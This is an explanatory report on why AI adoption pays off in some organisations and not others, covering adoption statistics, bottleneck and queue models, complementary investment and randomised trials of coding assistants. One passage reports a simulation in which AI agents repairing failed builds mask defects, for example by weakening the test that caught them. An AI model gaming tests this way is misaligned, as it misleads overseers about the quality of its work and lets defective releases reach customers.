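# Why AI adoption succeeds in some organisations and fails in others

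## What counts as adopting AI, and what counts as success

AI adoption means the regular use of an AI tool in real work. Buying a licence or giving staff a login is not enough, although vendors, journalists and many researchers call all of these adoption. Companies and public bodies have bought AI tools in large numbers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but they report very different results, even where they bought much the same product. Individual workers often finish tasks faster, while their employer often cannot find the gain in what it delivers or earns.

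Most of these tools run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code and produce new text or code on request. A coding assistant suggests or discusses code while a developer works. It might complete a half-written line or explain an error message, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion as it appears. A coding agent carries out a multi-step task, such as fixing a bug, with little or no supervision. It searches the files, edits several of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The developer then has a whole set of changes to check at once. Analysis assistants do knowledge work outside programming, including research, data analysis and drafting documents. One subscription can cover all of these uses. ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for organisations, now includes a coding agent called Codex, but *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji,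 Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT still accounted for the overwhelming majority of use up to March 2026.

### From access to financial return

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, complains that studies describe firms as adopting, using, implementing or investing in AI almost interchangeably, and rarely state which their data record. These stages are easy to distinguish. An organisation normally begins by buying access. It may then run a pilot, a limited trial before a decision on wider use. If the pilot goes well, staff start to use the tool regularly, or a system built on an AI model goes into production, meaning routine use in live operations. Managers may then change the work itself by dropping a step, moving people from writing to checking, or taking on jobs that used to cost too much. Any financial return comes as lower costs or higher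 sales, and companies usually look for it in EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a standard measure of operating profit).

An organisation can stop at any point along the way. Some stop at access. Chatterji and colleagues worked from usage logs, the automatic records of who used a tool, when and how much, and their data include weeks in which a customer paid for a workspace and nobody touched it. Complete disuse looks rare, at least among large firms: of 417 American public companies that they matched to accounts, all but seven sent some messages. The bigger differences lie in how much people use the tool. Larger companies were likelier to buy ChatGPT Enterprise but showed less use per employee once they had it. (Three of the five authors work for OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors. The logs also miss personal accounts and rival products.)

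Other organisations stop at the trial stage. In a Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized EU firms, reported in The Brussels Times article *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42 per cent already used AI or "algorithmic management", software that helps managers assign and monitor work. Most of those firms described their use as limited and experimental. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026), a case study of a single organisation, gives some idea of how staff see AI at this stage. One interviewee compared the tools to having lots of consultants on hand. Another thought colleagues could have made much better use of AI given the time already spent on it, and a third saw little use for it in the job.

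Regular use can also leave the work unchanged. Staff may draft emails with an assistant while the same people approve the same documents in the same order. Even when the work does change, it may bring no visible return. This is one possible reading of *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), in which nine in ten executives report no effect on employment or productivity. Part of the problem is that some returns are hard to measure. Castellacci argues that a payoff is easiest to show when a firm uses AI to improve efficiency, harder when it aims to win customers, and hardest when it searches for new products or knowledge. A company can count the hours it saves on invoices but will struggle to say what a better research programme was worth, at least for some years.

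The steps do not always come in order. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public sector professionals in four regions, found that 65 per cent of European respondents used generative AI, while only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted it. Workers there had started using it before their organisations bought access. An organisation can also be on several steps at once. Castellacci points out that a firm may have many AI applications, and proposes that researchers classify each application instead of the firm. A bank, for example, might have a fraud detector in production, a coding agent in a pilot and a chatbot subscription that nobody uses.

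"Success" therefore depends on which step someone measures. An IT department that counts logins will call a tool a success if staff open it every day, even if the finance director is disappointed that EBIT hasn't improved. To interpret any failure rate, including the often-repeated claim that 95 per cent of AI projects fail, readers need to know which step it measures.

### How many businesses use AI

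The main official figure for AI use by US businesses comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 per cent of businesses with employees had used AI, according to Census figures tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A year earlier the share was about 17 per cent.

The U.S. Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions during the previous two weeks, so one marketing employee using a chatbot is enough for a yes. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the question used until November 2025 covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Castellacci cites research in which 7 per cent of American firms reported using AI under the narrow question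 and 17 per cent under the broad one. Charts that join the two series therefore show a jump in adoption that comes from the change in wording.

A smaller change followed in the autumn of 2026. In September, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Since 19 October, the Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term was formerly AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), Willison traced the successive wordings and wondered whether the new one would affect the results. It seems to have made little difference. The share was 24.6 per cent in the last survey with the old term and 24.2 per cent in the first with the new one.

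Larger businesses are much more likely to use AI. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October, 40.7 per cent of businesses with 250 or more employees used it, compared with between 21 and 24 per cent of those with fewer than 50. Since most businesses are small, the share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work in one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer Census questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26, which about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten of those asked. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, but the share rises to 32 per cent when each firm is weighted by the size of its workforce. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions.

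Other measures of AI adoption give higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18 per cent of firms with a survey of individuals, about 41 per cent of whom reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. The spending-management company Ramp counts payments, and by that measure more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that the Ramp data miss free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily businesses use what they pay for. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that the data also describe Ramp's customers rather than American business in general. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports more than double the American rate. Some of that difference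 may be real, but the two countries' statistical offices do not ask the same question of the same range of firms, so the figures do not show how far ahead Finland is.

None of these statistics goes much beyond regular use. They do not measure whether the work changed or paid.

### Three adoption gaps

An adoption gap is the difference between having or using AI and gaining from it. The term covers three different problems, so it helps to specify which one.

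There is a gap between access and use when an organisation pays for AI tools that its people don't use. For example, a company might pay for 1,000 seats but have 300 active users in a typical week.

AI can make individuals faster without increasing what their organisation delivers. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for code reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with teammates. Sometimes the time one person saves creates extra work for someone else. *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of barriers to generative AI at work, contrasts reports of efficiency gains with reports that employees find their coworkers' AI-generated documents harder to work with.

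A gap opens between organisations when similar tools bring large gains to one and little or nothing to another. Castellacci describes how the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to 200,000 pages of KPMG's records of moving clients between software systems. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant, but they can't buy those records.

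The remedies also differ. Training may help when people aren't using their AI licences, but it will do little for a developer whose finished code is waiting in a queue.

### How a software change reaches users

To picture that queue, suppose an online shop's customers want to save a second delivery address. The change starts as a request describing what the software should do differently. A developer works out which parts of the program the change affects and writes the code, normally on a separate copy so that unfinished work cannot break the shop. The developer then submits a pull request, a set of code changes for others to review before it joins the main code.

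In review, another developer reads the changes, looks for mistakes and asks for corrections, sometimes over several rounds. Tests are small programs that run the software and compare what it does with what it should do. A test might save two addresses, choose the second and check that the parcel goes there. Many teams run these tests automatically as soon as a pull request opens, so testing and review overlap. Once the reviewer approves and the tests pass, someone merges the changes into the main code. Some companies then release the new version to customers within minutes, while others release changes in quarterly batches.

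Researchers' findings depend on which stage of this route they measure. Throughput is the number of work items finished in a period, such as merged pull requests per developer per month. But a merged pull request may wait weeks for release, and customers don't benefit until then. Delivery instability is how often released changes fail or need unplanned rework. A team that merges more code but checks it less can raise both its throughput and its instability. A coding assistant mainly speeds up writing code, while a coding agent can turn a request into an open pull request by itself, which leaves the reviewer with more to read.

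### Workload fit

Some work suits these tools far better than other work, whatever the organisation around it is like. Workload fit is how well a body of work suits an AI tool, and five questions go most of the way to judging it:

1. Can the tool do the task at all?
2. Does it have the context, meaning the documents, data and unwritten rules that a competent employee would draw on?
3. Is the result cheap to check? Chatterji and colleagues cite research that names the cost of using and verifying AI output as one reason why workers do not use AI for everything it can technically do.
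4. What does an error cost, and can anyone undo it?
5. How much of the job does the task fill? The arrangement of tasks matters here too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that AI carries out less of a job when the steps that suit it lie scattered among steps that do not.

A developer might want to add the courier's name to a well-tested web service that tells shoppers when a parcel will arrive. Current AI tools can easily write this sort of code. The service's documentation and existing code supply most of the context, the tests reveal mistakes within minutes, and the team can restore the previous version if the tests miss one. The task is a good fit for AI, with a reservation about the fifth question, because writing the code may be a small part of the developer's week.

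Using an AI coding tool to change an undocumented billing system is riskier than using it to change a web page. Such a system is typical legacy code, meaning older code that often has outdated technology, missing documentation or hidden dependencies. The tool may handle the programming language well, but it cannot trace a strange rounding rule to a contract from 2004 if the only person who remembered the contract has retired. Without tests, a wrong change can look right until thousands of customers receive bad invoices, and the company cannot undo refunds and apologies the way it can roll back a web page. Much of the work is finding out what the system does before anyone changes it. An assistant that explains old code may still be useful, because the developer can check the explanation against the code before changing anything.

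Analysis work varies just as much. For a weekly summary of sales by region, the assistant needs only one table, and an analyst can check the totals against the accounts in a few minutes and correct any mistake in the next edition. The summary may also be nearly the whole task. Deciding whether to acquire a competitor depends on private conversations, how well the two management teams get along and what the board will tolerate, and little of this is written down. The assistant can usefully summarise the target's accounts, but that is a small part of the decision. Nobody can check the answer for years, and a wrong one may cost the company more than it will ever spend on AI subscriptions.

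How well AI fits a task can change every few months, as better models arrive. The organisation has more control over the context it gives the model and how it checks the output. KPMG's staff had to work out which of three million documents were worth giving to the assistant, and a team with an undocumented billing system can write tests for it before letting an agent change the code. This work takes skilled people's time, which the software licence doesn't include.

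## Theory: why faster tasks may not make a faster organisation

Even when a tool suits the work and people use it well, the organisation may barely speed up. Economists and engineers have three main explanations. The faster task may be a small part of the whole job. The extra work may pile up at the next stage. Or the tool may help only after the organisation has spent a good deal more on changing how it works. A company can have all three problems at once, but the explanations rest on different assumptions and imply different remedies.

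### Limited share

Suppose a software change takes ten working days from request to release, and a developer spends three of those days writing code. A tool that doubles coding speed saves 1.5 days, so the change takes 8.5 days and delivery is 1.18 times as fast. Even if the tool wrote the code instantly, the other seven days would remain, so faster coding alone can make delivery at most 1.43 times as fast.

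The general formula is:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of total time that the task takes, and s is how many times faster the task becomes. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to hardware design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time producing candidate designs, a generator that works 20 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast.

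The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the other stages take as long as before. Real work overlaps, as *Between Spark and Silicon* points out, and a faster generator may save no time if its output was already waiting for a scheduled review. If a company releases software quarterly, code that developers finish three weeks early still goes out at the end of the quarter. Other stages can also take longer. If AI cuts coding by a day and a half but the code it writes takes an extra day to check, a ten-day change takes 9.5 days instead of 8.5.

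The assumptions can also be wrong in a way that understates AI's benefits. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, cites a 1988 reply to Amdahl by John Gustafson, who observed that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems. Developers may do the same. If they keep coding for three days in every ten, but at twice the speed, then in ten days they get through work that used to take 13, a gain of 30 per cent instead of 18. But this assumes the extra code needs no extra meetings, reviews or tests, which seems optimistic for most teams.

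### Bottlenecks

The limited-share formula works best when one person does every stage, because that person can use an hour saved on coding for other work. In most organisations, different people write, review and release code, so saving a developer an hour does not give the reviewer more time. Review may then become the bottleneck, the stage whose limited capacity sets the pace of the whole process.

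Economists often describe such limits with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (w × A^p + (1 − w) × H^p)^(1/p)

In a software team, Y could be the software it delivers, A its AI-assisted output, such as draft code, and H the human effort spent on everything else. The weight w sets the importance of A. The number p determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated an elasticity of 0.25 from software developers' work records. At that value, when the cost of A relative to H falls by 1 per cent, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of A to H by only 0.25 per cent.

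An elasticity of 0.25 means that p is −3. Give the two inputs equal weights and start both at 1, so that output is also 1. Doubling A raises output to (0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3), which is 1.21. If A becomes unlimited, its term drops to zero and output reaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. The first doubling therefore brings 21 of the 26 percentage points that any amount of AI could bring. Other elasticities give very different results:

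| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling A | Gain from unlimited A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | no ceiling |
| 5 | 48% | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as when a reviewer can read five pull requests a day however many arrive. At 0.5, with shares of time as the weights, the function becomes Amdahl's formula. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the same function for technology and human skill, and the elasticity of 5 comes from a worked example there. The gains from a first doubling differ by a factor of about two between elasticities of 0.25 and 5. The predictions differ more when AI becomes abundant, and a pilot of a few months won't show which is right.

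The function also shows how cutting staff too early can erase nearly all of the gain from AI. With an elasticity of 0.25 and unlimited AI-assisted output, the firm delivers 1.26 times its human effort. If it then cuts that effort by a fifth, its output falls back almost to where it started.

These examples assume that human effort is fixed and that the elasticity stays the same however much AI the firm uses. A manager can add reviewing effort by hiring reviewers or moving developers into that role. The elasticity may change if the tool becomes able to do the reviewers' job.

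### A review queue

The production function leaves out waiting, which can be the first thing developers notice. The simplest queue has one reviewer, who takes pull requests in order of arrival. In that case:

average time in the system = average review time / (1 − utilisation)

When reviews take up 60 per cent of the reviewer's available time (60 per cent utilisation), the average time from submitting a pull request to the end of its review is 2.5 times the length of a review. If AI helps the developers submit 40 per cent more pull requests, utilisation rises to 84 per cent and the average rises to 6.25 times the length of a review. For reviews that take an hour, that is an increase from two and a half hours to six and a quarter.

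The reviewer still has 16 per cent of the time free. But pull requests arrive irregularly, and the reviewer can't use a quiet Monday to read what comes in on Thursday. As utilisation rises, the reviewer has less free time to clear a backlog. If each AI-written change also took a fifth longer to review, utilisation would rise to just over 100 per cent, and the queue would keep growing as long as the changes kept coming.

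This formula assumes random arrivals, review times that vary widely (an exponential distribution) and a reviewer who works at the same pace whatever the backlog. But people often react to a backlog. Developers may shorten the queue by helping with reviews instead of writing new code. Reviewers may also skim, and a team that measures only waiting time would see a short queue and miss that more bad changes were reaching customers.

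*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) uses a computer model to simulate software teams with such queues. (DevOps is the practice of developing and operating software as one process.) Nobody has directly measured the model's AI settings, so the results show what follows from its assumptions and are not evidence of what happens in real companies.

Each simulated team has eight developers. The low-capability team has two reviewers, tests that catch 55 per cent of the remaining defects, and a release every 16 working hours. The high-capability team has four reviewers, tests that catch 85 per cent, smaller changes, and a release every two hours. AI cuts the time to write a change by 40 per cent. It also makes changes larger, raises the number of defects per line by 35 per cent, and makes changes of the same size take 30 per cent longer to review. The table compares each team without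 AI and with AI writing three-quarters of its changes.

| | Low capability, no AI | Low capability, with AI | High capability, no AI | High capability, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median hours from first saved code to release | 15.7 | 17.4 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planned releases per week | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| Releases that failed | 23.5% | 31.4% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Releases that were unplanned rework | 31.0% | 52.2% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

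AI-written code makes the low-capability team 10 per cent slower and the high-capability team 13 per cent faster. Without AI, the low-capability team's reviewers are busy 37 per cent of the time and a change waits about seven minutes for review. When AI writes three-quarters of the changes, the reviewers are busy about 81 per cent of the time and the wait is nearly three hours. If AI writes all the changes, the average wait reaches 72 hours. At three-quarters, the team also releases 44 per cent more often, which would look good on a dashboard, but every additional release is unplanned rework.

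The results depend heavily on whether AI leads developers to submit more changes. Alenezi ran another version in which developers start changes at the same pace as before and AI only shortens the time spent writing code. The low-capability team's delivery time then falls by 2.5 per cent instead of rising, though a larger share of releases still fails in both teams. The high-capability team's gain is also less certain than the table suggests. Across 600 combinations of assumptions, AI-written code shortened its delivery time in only 57 per cent of cases. Spare review capacity doesn't help much if the tool saves little writing time.

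### Complementary investment

A manager can shorten a queue within days by finding another reviewer, but other obstacles take years to remove. Complementary investment is spending on the skills, data, processes and reorganisation that a new technology needs before it produces benefits. The standard example is the electric motor.

Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80 per cent of the power capacity that drove factory machinery, according to Devine (1983). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports the economist Paul David's figure of less than 5 per cent for electric motors. Electric motors reached about 78 per cent in 1929, which Devine notes was 45 years after a factory first used one.

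David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to the old factories. Many still worked, so replacing them was not profitable. Owners often added electric motors to the existing layout, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. During the 1920s, firms built new plants in which each machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, firms could use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the rest.

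Productivity then rose quickly. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital used, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. David and Wright credit electricity with only part of this rise. Power had also become cheaper, investment was strong, and the end of mass immigration had raised wages, which gave employers reason to use labour more carefully. The episode is good evidence that redesign can matter more than the machine, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from redesign or how long gains from AI will take.

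Computers offer a closer comparison. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) describes a medical products manufacturer, given the pseudonym MacroMed, that bought flexible computer-controlled machinery to make a wider variety of products. It also stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines. Results were disappointing at first. Workers still believed they should avoid stopping a machine to change products, which had made sense with the old equipment, and they ran the new machines much like the old ones. Management eventually started again at a new site with hand-picked young employees who had little experience of the old methods. Productivity improved so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

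Competitors could have bought similar machines, just as KPMG's competitors can buy the same AI assistant. But they would still have had to work out how to use the machines.

Larger samples give some support to the story. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) found that computers, reorganised work, and new products and services are each worth more when a firm has the others. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that in an earlier version of that research, which surveyed about 400 large firms, those in the top half for both computer investment and decentralised decision-making were on average 5 per cent more productive than those above average in only one. In separate data on more than 600 firms from 1987 to 1994, the measured benefits of computers roughly equalled their costs over one year but were two to eight times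 as large over longer periods.

These are mostly correlations. Well-run firms may both buy more computers and organise work better, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt accept that cause probably runs in both directions. In *Organizational redesign, information technologies and workplace productivity*, Dostie and Jayaraman used a large, nationally representative dataset that followed workplaces over time, and found large returns to computer use. But computers and reorganisation sometimes complemented and sometimes replaced each other, and the gains from reorganisation varied by industry. "Buy the tool and reorganise" is therefore too simple as general advice, because a company needs a reason to think that a particular change will make its tool more useful.

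#### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also makes early results hard to interpret. For example, a firm with 100 employees might make 100 units a year, then take ten people off production for a year to clean up data, write tests and train colleagues. Output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, even though those ten people have built something valuable, because the accounts record their wages as a cost but don't record what they built as an asset. The next year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28 per cent, which overstates the improvement because part of that output comes from the previous year's work.

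*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) named this pattern after the shape of its graph. Official statistics understate productivity growth while firms make investments that the statistics miss, and later overstate it when those investments pay off. After adjusting for such investments related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure.

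Their estimate predates the current generation of AI tools. It also concerns how a whole economy is measured, whereas the early dip claimed in some surveys of developers would be a real loss of working speed. The J-curve doesn't guarantee that a particular firm's results will improve, and a firm's first-year accounts look the same whether its training was useful or not.

### When AI reviews the code too

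One objection is that people will not always do the later stages. Coding agents already run tests and correct their own mistakes, and AI may soon also do most of the reviewing, releasing and repairing. A theory that assumes people do a fixed share of the work could then soon be out of date.

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends Amdahl's formula to cover this by giving each stage its own speed-up. Each stage's share of the time is divided by its speed-up, and the overall speed-up is 1 divided by the sum of the results. In the ten-day change with three days of coding, the other seven days might be two of review, one of testing, and four of agreeing on requirements and getting approvals. Doubling the speed of coding, review and testing would make delivery 1.43 times as fast, the same gain as making coding alone instant. Making all three instant would make delivery 2.5 times as fast.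 The objection is therefore right that the ceiling can rise a long way, but the remaining four days would all be requirements and approvals, which the organisation would have to shorten to go any faster.

The queue improves too if people stop reading what the AI has reviewed. If AI fully handled a third of the pull requests in the earlier example, the reviewer's utilisation would drop from 84 to 56 per cent and the average time in the system would drop to about 2.3 review times, slightly less than before the extra code arrived. An AI reviewer that only adds comments for a person to read could make the queue longer.

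Handing the later stages to agents also brings risks. In another part of the simulation, Alenezi gave agents the work of writing tests, repairing failed builds, releasing software and recovering from failures, while people continued to review. Without AI-written code, delivery time fell by 22 per cent in the low-capability team and 8 per cent in the high-capability one, and both recovered from failures much faster. But the high-capability team's failed releases rose from 0.31 to 0.41 a week, because the simulated agents sometimes mask a defect when repairing a failure, for example by weakening the test that found it. Strong tests find more defects, so they give agents more opportunities to do this.

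When AI also wrote three-quarters of the changes, both teams delivered faster than with no AI, but the number of failed releases per week more than doubled in each. In these runs, the agents are assumed to mask 15 per cent of the defects they handle. They always lowered the share of the high-capability team's releases that failed when they masked less than 5 per cent of defects, but almost never did when they masked 20 per cent or more. Whether AI can safely take over these stages may depend on how often it masks defects, and companies would be wise to measure that before they remove the human check.

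Complementary investment is harder to automate. Someone has to decide which changes AI may approve, who is responsible for mistakes and how to detect them. AI may reduce some of this work by writing missing tests or documenting old systems. But a company that still requires two people to sign off on every release won't release faster just because a model can review code.

The objection is most serious for the elasticity of 0.25, because that figure describes how people and tools worked together when the data were collected. A tool that takes on more of the human work could make it obsolete.

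### How to check the theory

If the limited-share explanation is right, delivery will improve by less than the assisted task does, and anyone with good time records can calculate how much less. Gains should be largest in jobs that consist mostly of the assisted task. If a team that spends 30 per cent of its delivery time on coding delivers twice as fast after adding a tool that speeds up only coding, either the time records are wrong or something else has changed.

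If bottlenecks are the problem, the gain should shrink from one stage to the next. Developers would write much more code, open somewhat more pull requests and release few additional features, and work would wait longer at the stage that lacks capacity. Adding capacity there should raise throughput even if the AI tool stays the same. If reviewers skim to keep up, delivery instability should rise instead of waiting times. If reviewers have plenty of free time and releases still don't increase, the team probably has a different problem.

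The complementary investment explanation predicts that gains will grow over time and differ widely between organisations with the same tool, with larger gains for those that changed their data, skills or processes to suit it. This explanation is the easiest of the three to abuse, because a company with no gains can always say it is too early to see them. A fair test compares organisations that made these investments with similar ones that only bought licences, over a period fixed in advance. If the first group does no better by the end, the explanation has failed for that tool and those investments.

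## Randomised trials of coding tools: which tasks and developers gain

All three explanations begin with a tool that speeds up some task. Researchers have tested whether coding tools do this by running randomised trials, in which chance decides which developers may use AI, or on which tasks. If a company just compares its AI users with everyone else, it may be comparing keen developers with reluctant ones, or easy work with hard. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the tool, including qualities nobody measured. If the trial is large enough, the tool is the most likely explanation for any difference in results.

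A trial's result applies only to the people, tasks and tools tested. Researchers like short exercises with clear instructions, because many people can do the same one and a program can mark it. But these exercises don't require anyone to find out what a customer wanted, work out how a ten-year-old program behaves or wait for a reviewer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that controlled experiments can establish causes but vary in how closely their tasks resemble real work. If coding takes three days of a ten-day software change, even a perfect trial of coding speed doesn't cover the other seven.

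### Early trials of GitHub Copilot

The first trials mostly tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that went on general sale in June 2022. In the best known, published in 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues recruited programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked them all to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 55.8 per cent less time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, as 21 to 89 per cent. So Copilot clearly helped, but the size of the saving is very uncertain. Less experienced programmers gained more.

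The task was close to ideal for the tool. It needed almost no context, mistakes had no consequences, and the programmers only had to write code. They could see the automatic tests that their server had to pass. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, say that the AI model had probably learned from many similar programs.

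Cui and colleagues ran field experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to Copilot completed 26 per cent more tasks on average, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). The gain was concentrated among junior developers, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports little or no measurable gain for senior developers who knew their code well.

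The 26 per cent estimate is less certain than the sample size suggests. Lobentanzer reports estimates of 12.9 to 21.8 per cent more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more at Accenture, both below the average for all three companies. Cui and colleagues stressed that their estimates were imprecise and that many developers did not use the tool as assigned. If Copilot raises its users' output by 20 per cent but only half of the developers offered it use it, comparing everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it will show a gain of 10 per cent. Researchers can correct for this, but the corrected estimate is less precise.

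Pull request counts can also overstate output. A developer with an AI tool may split one change into three requests, which raises the count even though the team has delivered nothing extra. Becker and colleagues designed their trial to avoid this problem by fixing the tasks before deciding which ones would allow AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and ten years of history, and had strict standards for new code.

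Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. AI was allowed on 136 of the 246 tasks, and tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers submitted the finished work for the project's usual review, and the recorded time included any corrections the reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

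Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. In a later update, METR (2026) gave a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent longer. The simple averages differed by 34 per cent, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. The 19 per cent figure corrects for this using the developers' own forecasts.

Becker and colleagues labelled the activity in 74 usable screen recordings and found that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the tool and checking its output, and they were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

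The researchers examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it did not help.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The tool lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The last three are problems of workload fit. Becker and colleagues left open whether inexperience with Cursor explains the slowdown instead, because they had too few developers to compare small groups reliably. Only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down by a similar amount to the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

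METR studied only sixteen developers and chose a setting in which AI had relatively little to offer. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models, so a company that cites the 19 per cent figure as evidence about today's coding agents is going against their advice.

### Perceived and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had spent about 80 minutes but had actually spent about 119. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent.

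The developers distinguished long tasks from short ones reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. One possible reason is that working with AI takes less effort, so an hour of it feels shorter, though Becker and colleagues found only mixed evidence that developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

People can also underestimate the gain. The programmers in Peng's trial guessed that Copilot had made them about 35 per cent more productive, well below the measured effect. A manager therefore can't correct a staff survey by subtracting a standard amount.

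The wider research shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants. In the papers that set out to study productivity, 71 per cent of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive and 7 per cent were negative, compared with 55 per cent and 14 per cent of those based on objective measures. The studies measured different things, so these figures can't show how far any individual developer misjudges AI, but they are a reason to ask how a productivity figure was measured.

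Newer tools have raised people's estimates a lot. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be honest. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the project may hardly have needed one.

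Even the lower figures may be unreliable. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

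### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and gives reasons not to trust them. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and 47 joined from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

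| Experiment and developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. At face value, they suggest that AI had stopped slowing developers down and might have begun to help. The developers with the highest hopes for the tools were the most likely to be missing, because by then many did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part.

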